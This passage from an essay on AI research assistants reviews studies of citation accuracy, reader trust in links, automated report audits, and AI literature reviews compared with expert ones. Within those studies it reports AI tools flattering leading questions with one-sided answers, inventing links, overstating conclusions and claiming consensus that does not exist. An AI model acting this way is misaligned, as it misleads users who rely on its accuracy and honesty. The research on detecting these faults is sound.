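| Scope | Test scores; nine studies of primary pupils |
| Supporting | A; B, C and D (one survey); F |
| Opposing | G (only pupils under ten); H |
| Limiting | I (too small to rule out a gain); J (a gain only over ten, in arithmetic) |

A writer who sees this entry is unlikely to write "research shows that homework works" by accident. However, the labels depend on the account. If it said that homework makes no difference for pupils under ten, G would become supporting evidence and F opposing evidence. J appears only as a limit on someone else's conclusion, although it argues for a position of its own. It is safer to write one entry for each position, or to make the disagreement itself the account. ScholarStack does the second when findings conflict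 under comparable conditions, and it separately describes differences that come from the study conditions.

Two of its rules would suit any research assistant. The model may cite only statements already in the collection, so it can't invent a source. A new synthesis also counts as unchecked even if every statement in it has passed a check, because correct statements can be combined into a wrong conclusion.

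The ScholarSeed team tested the system on the related-work sections of 64 papers. A second version used the same model and writing instructions but read the full texts. Wrong citations fell from 2.14% of claims with full texts to 1.10% with ScholarStack, and false claims fell from 1.81% to 1.15%. But claims that the check could not verify rose from 4.23% to 5.31%, so the share of true claims improved only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The test covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the three labels contributed.

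The gap was far larger on questions that require several papers. An LLM judge gave ScholarStack's answers 18.4 points out of 20 and answers written from the full texts 8.5. On one of the five parts of the score, whether the wording is as firm as the evidence allows, ScholarStack's answers got 3.9 out of 4 and the full-text answers 0.9. The full-text answers got only 1.1 out of 4 for correctness, which is surprisingly low for a model given the right papers. Something else may have gone wrong with those answers, so I don't expect a gain of this size elsewhere.

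### How many readers follow the links

Citations help only the readers who use them. The Reuters Institute figure of 4% who always or often click through covers everyone surveyed, the large majority of whom don't get news from chatbots. Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, reports that 42% of chatbot news users in the same survey always or often click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Those who click are more likely than users of search engines or social media to do so because they want to verify the news or learn about its source.

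Other surveys asked different questions and mostly found lower figures. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode. The association has an interest in the result because its members lose income when readers don't click. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that about a third of people who see AI answers in search consistently click the source links, while 28% rarely or never do.

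The Pew Research Center recorded people's browsing and found that Google users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and in 15% of visits without one. The summary isn't necessarily the whole cause. In the searches run for *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), Google gave AI answers to 49% of queries phrased as questions but only 4% of those looking for a particular website, and people who want a particular website nearly always click.

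Simon (2026), who co-wrote the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of respondents to the report's survey had seen AI-generated search answers in the past week.

### Trust in citations that are wrong

Li and Aral tested whether citations make people trust an answer. They showed Google's AI answers on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccines, to 4,927 people representative of US adults. Some participants saw the answers without reference links, and others saw them with links, some valid and some broken or invented. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

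Links made people trust the answer more and made them more willing to share it, and valid and invalid links had the same effect. The effect was larger for people with less education. Participants read prepared answers rather than answers to their own searches, so people with more at stake might look more carefully.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a live experiment with a commercial chatbot (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*). The chatbot's answers came with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, or people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to check.

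Readers' general trust in AI answers seems to come from using them rather than checking them. Simon reports that 75% of people who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers, but only 21% chose reliability as a reason for using AI, while 64% chose speed and ease.

An assistant that marks its doubts may lose some of this trust. When Li and Aral used colours to show how confident the AI was in parts of its answer, people trusted the answer less, whether the colours signalled high or low confidence. This gives companies that want users to trust their product some reason not to mark inferences. An assistant should mark them anyway, because lower trust is reasonable when a conclusion is uncertain. A plain phrase such as "my inference" may work differently from coloured text, but Li and Aral didn't compare the two.

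### Who gets the credit and the blame

Readers judge an answer partly by the outlet it cites. In the Ipsos survey, more than 90% trusted an AI answer when it cited a source they completely trusted, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it (Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*). Citing a respected newspaper can therefore make readers more likely to trust a claim that the newspaper only reported someone else making.

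The same link can damage the newspaper when the answer is wrong. The press release for the EBU's 2025 study of news answers refers to BBC research in which people who noticed errors blamed news providers as well as AI developers, even though the assistant had made the mistake. I know of no experiment that changes whom an answer names and measures whom readers blame, so the benefit of better wording is uncertain.

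The evidence still favours naming whoever holds the view in the sentence itself. Most readers will not open the link, and a link reassures them even when it leads nowhere useful. If the sentence attributes the minister's opinion to "the newspaper", readers will credit or blame the newspaper for it. Links are still necessary for the minority who check them and for anyone auditing the text, but the sentence should be accurate for readers who never open them.

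### The homework answer, written twice

Both versions below use the same ten invented sources, and the letters stand for links. The first is flattened:

> Research shows that homework has a modest positive effect on test scores in primary school (A, B, C, D, E, F). The benefit is greater for pupils over ten, because they find it easier to work alone (J). Some studies have found smaller effects, but differences in method and sample size may explain this (G, H, I). The evidence suggests that regular homework is worthwhile, particularly in the last years of primary school, although results vary by child and subject.

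The second names holders and keeps the positions apart:

> Researchers disagree about whether homework helps. In pupils under ten, two studies that assigned homework at random found no gain (G, H) and one found a gain (F). In older pupils, F found a gain and H did not. Where teachers chose who got homework, studies found gains overall (A; one survey reported in B, C and D) or only over age ten (J, in arithmetic). Study I was too small to settle the question. The education minister says homework raises results, but gives no evidence (E). I infer that age may explain some of the disagreement.

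The first version cites all ten sources, and a parent who opens A will find a study that reports a gain and probably stop checking. But its first sentence counts the minister as research and one survey as three studies. "Greater for pupils over ten" should be "only for pupils over ten", since G and H found no gain at all. The version also replaces the "may" in J's explanation with "because", which presents a possibility as fact. The verdict that homework is worthwhile is the assistant's own, but it has no source and isn't labeled as such.

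The second version is harder to read, and a parent might reasonably want a shorter answer. If so, the details of A, I and the survey can be cut first. The age limit and the conflict between F and the two studies that found no gain should stay, because they could change what the parent decides.

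## Auditing the finished report

Researchers have built automatic audits that check a finished report for dead links, unsupported statements, one-sided answers and overstated conclusions. Their methods are also useful to someone checking a report by hand, and their results show where errors tend to occur.

### Two grids for one answer

DeepTRACE, the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, starts from an answer as a user sees it. A script copies the text, the citations and the list of sources from the tool's public website. An LLM splits the text into statements and marks filler such as "That's a great question!" Another program tries to download the full text of each source. About 15% of the links failed because of paywalls or missing pages, and the researchers left those sources out.

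The LLM judge then fills in the support grid, one statement and one source at a time. The table combines the support and citation grids for the researchers' example, an answer with seven statements and five sources.

| Statement | Cites | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source 1 | Source 1 supports it |
| 2 | Source 2 | Source 2 supports it |
| 3 | Sources 1 and 3 | No listed source supports it |
| 4 | Source 2 | Source 2 supports it |
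| 5 | Source 5 | Source 5 supports it |
| 6 | Source 4 | Source 4 does not support it, but another listed source does |
| 7 | None | No citation to check |

Besides the citation accuracy of 4/7, the grids give three more measures:

- Citation thoroughness is the share of all true support that the answer cites. The support grid contains ten matches between a statement and a source, and the answer cites four of them, so the score is 4/10.
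- The unsupported share counts relevant statements that no listed source supports. One of the seven statements is filler, and of the other six only statement 3 lacks support, which gives 1/6.
- Source necessity is the share of listed sources that the answer needs. Three of the five are enough to support everything that has support, which gives 3/5.

Statements 3 and 6 both have bad citations. An editor can fix statement 6 by changing the link, but has to find a new source for statement 3 or delete it.

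Low thoroughness is often harmless. The claim "Some studies find that homework raises results" needs only one or two good citations. Adding B, C and D from the homework example would raise the thoroughness score without adding evidence, since all three use the same survey.

### Results from August 2025

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public AI tools on or shortly before 27 August 2025. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed 135 of the questions, and the other 168 were debate questions. The researchers describe nine systems, but their results cover eleven configurations.

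| Configuration | One-sided answers to debate questions | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| YouChat ARI (about 199 sources per answer) | 0.0% | 62.9% | 39.3% |
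| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4.5 web search | 90.4% | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| Perplexity search | 83.4% | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| You.com search | 51.6% | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| Bing Chat | 48.7% | 23.1% | 65.8% |

Longer research did not reliably produce better-supported statements. Every deep research mode except GPT-5's had a larger share of unsupported statements than any of the four older search tools at the bottom of the table. The deep research modes did hedge more, with at most 20% of their debate answers both one-sided and strongly confident, compared with 82% for Perplexity's ordinary search.

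Some of these figures don't fit together. The researchers' table gives Gemini a citation accuracy of 50.3%, but their text gives 40.3%. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations. If 58% of those citations were accurate, about three statements per answer had support. But only about seven statements per answer were relevant, so if 2.5% of those had support, the average was much less than one per answer. The 58% and 2.5% figures can both be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements.

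In three configurations, including GPT-5's deep research mode, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. This should almost never happen because the two shares have different denominators, so one figure may have been copied from the other. The finding that GPT-5's deep research mode leads on citation accuracy is more believable than the exact shares of unsupported statements.

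### Leading questions and a fallible judge

The debate questions come from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, but many of them ask for only one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also asked GPT-5's deep research mode why we should ban bottled water and then why we should not. Each time it mostly argued for the side in the question. They call this sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's apparent opinion.

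A librarian asked "why should we ban bottled water?" might also fetch only the case for a ban. The high rates of one-sided answers therefore apply to people who ask leading questions, and neutral wording would probably lower them. However, the scoring understates the problem because it counts an answer as balanced if it contains a single opposing sentence. A better test would ask each question with neutral wording and with wording that leads toward each side, then count the positions in each answer.

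The judge is the other weak point. Its correlation with the annotators was 0.62 in the human check of 100 pairs. If about half of those pairs had support, the judge and the annotators agreed on roughly 81 of them. Such a judge lowers high scores and raises low ones. If it wrongly rejects 19% of good citations and wrongly accepts 19% of bad ones, a tool with perfect citations would score only 81%.

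An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of good citations that the judge accepts, and f is the share of bad ones it accepts. With s = 0.81 and f = 0.19, the figure for GPT-5's deep research mode would rise from 79% to about 97%, and the figure for its web search would fall from 31% to 20%. Nobody measured the two error rates separately, so these corrected figures are only an illustration, but they show that a judge's moderate agreement with people can hide large differences between tools.

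### Links that lead nowhere

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes an early test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism of whether AI search tools can identify a source. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries. Google returned the original article among its first three results for every excerpt.

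The tools often guessed instead of declining to answer. Some invented links, and some cited a copy of the article on another site instead of the original. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones, and licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee correct citations. The tools tested are now out of date, and some of the publishers blocked AI crawlers, which made the task harder. The study is still a useful baseline because it tested for misattribution directly.

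Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted invented links on a much larger scale. Their program requested every page that a model had cited and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy meant that the page was real but had gone offline, so they counted a dead link as invented only if it had no saved copy. These are the results for five of the ten models they compared.

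| Model | Links | Invented | Real but offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined figure mostly reflects Gemini's rate. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than most of the search models did.

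Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors as dead. Gaps in the archive inflate the rates, since a real page that it never saved counts as invented. This may affect specialised pages most.

The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a separate set of questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

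Dead links are also the easiest fault to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line link checker and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged. The checker couldn't classify 10 to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors.

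A working link can still lead to an irrelevant source. *BizSage* (2026), which presents a system for business research, checked whether each reference existed, had correct details and was on topic. It found no invented references among 894 from its own system. A competing system had invented five, but about 40% of its real references came from unrelated fields, and a link test would have passed them. The developers were comparing their own product with its rivals, using only 20 texts per system.

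### Working links without support

A neat citation is weak evidence that the model used the source. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

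In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on research questions to measure how often the support is missing. A program without an LLM extracted each sentence and its links. The researchers then checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence, using an LLM judge for the last two checks. These are seven of the 14 models.

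| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, so dead links may now be a small problem for the best models. Links that didn't support the text were a much larger problem. Support rates ranged from 39% to 77% for the leading companies' models and from 24% to 51% for the three open-weight models. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page about the right subject will probably trust the sentence, but the page could easily fail to support it.

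Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for each question.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the decline to information overload. The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% throughout, so the models kept finding suitable pages but got worse at reporting their contents.

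The size of the decline is uncertain because Onweller and colleagues don't state how many citations each row covers. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations, and Opus 4.6's 80.0% from as few as five. With 14 citations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 92%, so GPT-5.4's drop to 17% would still be clear. With five, Opus 4.6's interval would run from 38% to 96%, which includes all of its later scores. The main comparison may also have a smaller sample than the 130 questions the researchers report, because every model's rate of finished reports is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions per model.

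Shortened source texts may also have lowered the scores. The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, about 800 words, when it decided whether the page was on the topic. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the fact check had a limit, and they didn't compare short texts with full ones. If the same limit applied, a figure from the results section of a long study would count as unsupported. Scores were near 80% at two tool calls, so a limit would not have ruined every score. It could still have contributed to the decline if models cite details from deeper in their sources after more research. Rerunning the check with full texts would show whether it did.

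Another rule probably lowered the scores. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program linked it to the uncited sentences before it too. For example, in "Many parents worry about homework. One trial found a gain (F)," the check would look for parents' worries in study F and find none.

An assistant should search widely and check each citation against the passage it came from, rather than search less. Two tool calls may give accurate citations to the first page of results, but the search for the homework question needed five queries to find every position.

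### One claim in nine in Google's summaries

Google says more than two billion people see its AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received an overview for 7,583 of them. An LLM split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the pages the overview cited.

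| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The pages support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. In one contradicted claim, an overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft only loops around it. The last row is a small-scale form of flattening. For example, an overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, as Netflix did, although another cited page gave 2023.

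The measured rate of unsupported claims is probably too high. Xu and colleagues could not download pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed between the search and the download, so some correct claims looked wrong. The list of claims was also incomplete, because the LLM that extracted them missed about one fact in six.

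This rate does not mean that Google's citations are far better than those in the study by Onweller and colleagues. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the cited pages together, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it was wrong. Statement 6 in the DeepTRACE illustration would pass their test but fail the one Onweller and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues' questions were also easier, since they came from trending searches, half of them about sport, and many had a factual answer. Google showed overviews for only 7.5% of the queries about politics, where flattening would matter more.

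### Repairing overstated conclusions

The most recent of these audits is Singha Roy and colleagues' October 2026 study of overstated conclusions. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 cited 1,458 documents in its reports and opened 34 of them, or 2%. For the rest, it had only what the search tool returned.

The researchers then tested a fix by having two models write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that their judge rated materially misleading.

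| Model | Original report | Instructions only | Full documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

Each measure alone helped a little, and the two together removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. Telling the model to be careful is more useful when it is also given the limits.

Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports about as well with a list of the evidence for and against each claim as with the full documents. Their scores on expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points with the list, compared with 4.1 and 9.7 points with the full documents. The list was between a fifth and a tenth of the length of the documents, so an auditor's notes can go straight back to the writing model.

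Human checks suggest that the judge is too strict. Of the conclusions it rated as materially misleading, only 62% got the same rating from a human annotator. If that share applied to every model, about 17% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions would be both flagged by the judge and confirmed by a person, instead of the 27% reported earlier. Including misleading conclusions that the judge missed would raise the figure.

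### When one model checks another

Most of these audits depend on an LLM judge, and the judge's setup can change the result. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which two judges discussed their verdicts for up to three rounds. Pairing a very small judge with a strong one raised its measured accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, while pairs of strong judges changed by five points at most. But the program recorded the answer as "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first reply, and because it saved only the verdicts, nobody could tell afterwards how often that had happened. An auditor should save the judge's full replies.

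How much text the judge sees at once also matters. Liu and colleagues warn that judges given all the documents together tend to merge or overlook contradictions. Checking each claim against each document avoids this, but 50 claims and 20 documents require 1,000 checks. Xu and colleagues gave their judge all the cited pages of an overview at once, so their 1.4% figure for pages that disagree may be too low. Their human check could not reveal an undercount, because the two people who confirmed 98 of 100 verdicts read only the pages that the judge had matched to each claim.

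A second model's opinion is weaker evidence than it seems. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that two systems which misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. If both read "no clear gain" in study I as "no gain", their agreement makes the mistake seem better supported. A judge model from the same company as the writing model may also be biased towards its own style. A useful check relies on something other than a model's opinion, such as a search for the exact quote, a request to the cited link or a person reading the passage.

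### Position coverage as a calculation

None of the audits above would notice that a report had left out study J. Position coverage can, and it takes only a list and a few minutes:

position coverage = positions that the synthesis reports / positions on the list

A position counts only if the text states it without changing it, so "greater for pupils over ten" does not cover J.

The auditor has to choose a list of positions to score the report against. One choice is the three positions in the homework sources. Another is the four possible answers that the searcher wrote before looking for documents, which also include the answer that homework lowers scores. The table shows the scores of four versions of the homework report against both lists. The last two versions are the flattened and rewritten answers from the end of the previous section.

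| Text | Citation accuracy | Coverage of positions in the sources | Coverage of answers listed before the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only the gains in A, B, C, D and F | 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 3 | 1 out of 4 |
| The same, plus "H found no gain" | 6 out of 6 | 2 out of 3 | 2 out of 4 |
| Flattened answer | 5 out of 10 | 1 out of 3 | 1 out of 4 |
| Rewritten answer | 12 out of 12 | 3 out of 3 | 3 out of 4 |

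A strict checker would reject the flattened answer's citations of E, G, H, I and J, giving it 5 out of 10. A lenient judge that accepts partial support could pass all ten.

The auditor can also use the longer list to detect a one-sided search. If the search had returned only A to F, the first text would still score 1 out of 4. The rewritten answer would score 4 out of 4 if it also said that the search found no study reporting lower scores. Because that is a claim about the search, the auditor should give credit for it only if the search log contains a query for such studies.

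Neither score measures whether each position got the right amount of space. If a position has no real support, the auditor has to list it only as something the search looked for, or reports will score higher for false balance.

### A checklist for one hour

GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 142 statements in the DeepTRACE audit. At three minutes each, checking every statement would take about seven hours, so a reader with one hour can check only a sample. Checking ten random claims is usually enough to detect a bad report, but even if all ten pass, the true error rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Two or more failures are strong grounds for a full check, because they would occur in about 9% of samples from a report with a 5% error rate and about 85% of samples from one with a 30% error rate.

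Sampling only the claims that sound doubtful is unwise. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper studied poetry workshops and had not tested memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was their own. The precise figure would have made the claim look checked to anyone else.

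1. Minutes 0 to 5: before reading the report, write down every answer to the question that somebody might defend, including the ones you think are wrong.
2. Minutes 5 to 12: read the report once. Underline its two main conclusions and any sentence that picks a winner or begins with "research shows". Choose ten cited claims at random, for example every twelfth one.
3. Minutes 12 to 37: open the source of each chosen claim and search the page for a number or an unusual word from the sentence. Read the paragraph around it. Check who makes the claim, whom it covers, how firmly they word it and whether any quotation is exact. If an AI tool finds the passage for you, read it on the original page.
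4. Minutes 37 to 47: for each main conclusion, open the most important source and read the part on its limitations. Look for evidence against the conclusion, and check whether several of the cited papers use the same data.
5. Minutes 47 to 54: tick off the answers on your list that the report states correctly. Run one search for each missing answer, in words its defenders would use.
6. Minutes 54 to 60: correct or delete what failed, and soften any conclusion whose limits you found. If two or more of the ten claims failed, hold the report back until someone has checked the rest. Note which claims you checked, so that the next person can start with the others.

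## Comparing AI literature reviews with expert ones

Checking single claims can show that a report misquotes a source, but rarely that it misrepresents a whole field. To test for that, researchers choose a literature that specialists have already reviewed by hand, have AI tools review it too, and ask specialists to judge the result. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, from November 2026, covers the whole review process, from finding the articles to proposing new research.

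### A dispute over the name of a weather pattern

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. In 1968 the meteorologists Carlson and Ludlam described it as warm, dry air lying above a moist layer. Later writers used the name for that airstream, the wider weather pattern around it, or both, and some applied it to humid air near the ground. In 2025 David Schultz and two co-authors published a review of this confusion, based on 102 articles that contain the phrase. They judged that 18 discussed the plume in substance and 84 mentioned it in passing.

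Schultz and a new team then used the review as a benchmark. Five tools searched for its 102 articles: the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and two coding agents that work on the user's own computer, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5). The best tool found 42 articles, and all five together found 57. With a university library login, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15.

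Without controlled access, the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. They also missed one of the four articles that the benchmark review treats as essential. A paywall can therefore remove a position, especially an older one, from a review.

For the remaining steps, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (a Google assistant that answers from uploaded documents) received all 102 articles. Each first built a database with one row per article. Nearly all their quotations were exact, and all three correctly identified the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth. But of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing, Codex also put 66 in that group, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34. Codex therefore counted 84 in-depth articles instead of 18.

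The tools also recorded whether each article used the name for the airstream, the weather pattern or both. For each use, they matched the benchmark database on 64% to 75% of the articles. A reviewer needs this information to report which position each article takes in the dispute.

### The prompt and the experts' marks

Each tool then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, including the origin of the air, areas of agreement and disagreements. The researchers' prompt set strict rules:

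- Cite a source and page for every claim.
- Label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles.
- Give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions, and do not turn a repeated but unsupported claim into a fact.
- Call something a consensus only if the sources demonstrate it.
- Write "Not established by the provided sources" where evidence is missing.
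- End with a table that lists, for every theme, the claim, the sources for it, the sources that contradict or qualify it, the strength of the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

Two specialists scored the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A was Schultz, and Reviewer B was Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had no part in the 2025 review. The table shows their average scores across the ten themes.

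| Reviewer and tool | Writing | Depth | Accuracy | Insight | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Claude Code | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| A, NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| A, Codex | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| B, Claude Code | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| B, NotebookLM | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| B, Codex | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Reviewer A clearly preferred Claude Code, while Reviewer B found the three tools about equal. They gave the same mark in 24% of cases and marks within one point in 67%. Two people choosing marks at random would agree that closely in 20% and 52% of cases, so the ranking of the tools means little. Both reviewers found the texts more accurate than insightful.

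All three tools cited the four essential articles, and none cited an article that does not exist. Codex and Claude Code also proposed research similar to what the 2025 review recommends, such as tracing where the air comes from across many events.

### Errors of viewpoint and attribution

On the theme of agreement, NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade such claims without proof. Schultz noted that all three tools used unusually confident language on this theme. Asking only for agreement may encourage this.

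NotebookLM also credited a 2024 article with a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript, so a reader would take the referee's view for the authors' own. The page number NotebookLM gave does not exist in the article.

One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the 102 articles also describe it this way, and the sentence would pass a citation check. But this description contradicts the 1968 definition, so the synthesis presented one side of the dispute as fact. None of the tools identified Spain as lying on the path of air from Africa, which is central to the argument over the plume's origin.

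The tools also chose their sources differently. Claude Code cited 79 articles, including all 18 substantial ones, but the other 61 mention the plume only in passing. Codex cited 27 and left out five of the substantial articles, four of them from 2020 or later, so a reader of its synthesis would miss much of the recent work.

The researchers partly blame their prompt for the lack of insight, because its rules all penalised unsupported statements without rewarding justified interpretations. They also hadn't defined the three labels, which both reviewers found unclear. Anyone who asks a tool to separate findings from interpretations should define each label and give an example.

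An AI draft also claimed a false consensus in a more consequential dispute, over how stable the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is. This set of currents moves heat through the Atlantic and so affects the world's climate. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists reworked a report drafted by Google's Gemini. The draft claimed "full scientific consensus" that the AMOC is weakening. The scientists contradicted this and lowered the stated confidence, from medium to low, that humans caused the weakening. They also added measurements, missing from the draft, which suggest that the currents have been more stable than researchers thought.

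Buck and colleagues report that 93.9% of the draft's sentences survived into the final text, but they counted a sentence as surviving if the final report covered the same theme, so a claim that the scientists reversed could count. The draft had no counterpart for 58.3% of the final sentences. The work took about 46 hours, and the scientists estimated that it would normally take 100 to 200. No group did the same job without AI. Some of the paper's authors work for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

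### Mixed sources and qualitative findings

In August 2026, Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (*Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM on a more varied collection of 244 documents on AI and work, made up of 103 research papers, 30 industry reports, 30 policy briefs and 81 news articles and blog posts. Two experts first decided which documents were relevant, agreeing on 92% of them. The AI systems then did four tasks, and the experts judged the anonymised results.

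| Task | Better results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for relevance | Claude matched the experts on 82.8% of documents | GPT-5 kept 91.8% of the relevant documents but also many irrelevant ones |
| Extracting details | Over 90% of titles and publishers were right | Three systems named the right author for only 63% to 68% of news items |
| Analysing single documents | About 4 out of 5 for summaries of methods and key findings | 2.9 to 3.5 for future directions |
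| Synthesis | All four systems reported contradictions between sources | Little attention to workers' well-being and cultural differences |

The low figures for authors matter for attribution, although some of the errors may be differences in spelling, because the experts required an exact match. The success with contradictions is likely because the prompt called for the five biggest ones and for differences between types of source.

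Shafqat and colleagues then applied the method to 1,893 documents. Industry reports emphasized productivity and wage growth, while research and policy papers emphasized uncertainty and uneven risks. A blended summary would hide who holds the optimistic view. One instruction, to list consensus themes in order of frequency, makes that distinction harder to preserve. News and blog posts made up 80% of the larger collection, so counting documents would mostly show what the media repeat.

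*On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (Pizard, Moreira and colleagues, October 2025) reports two trials of using AI to combine non-numerical findings, such as themes from interviews. The researchers compared the AI results with syntheses they had made by hand and never published, so no model could have seen them.

In the first trial, researchers asked ChatGPT which problems two position papers on software engineering had reported. In one test, they told it to imitate a consensus among several experts, which led it to misread several of the papers' arguments and substantially distort their meaning.

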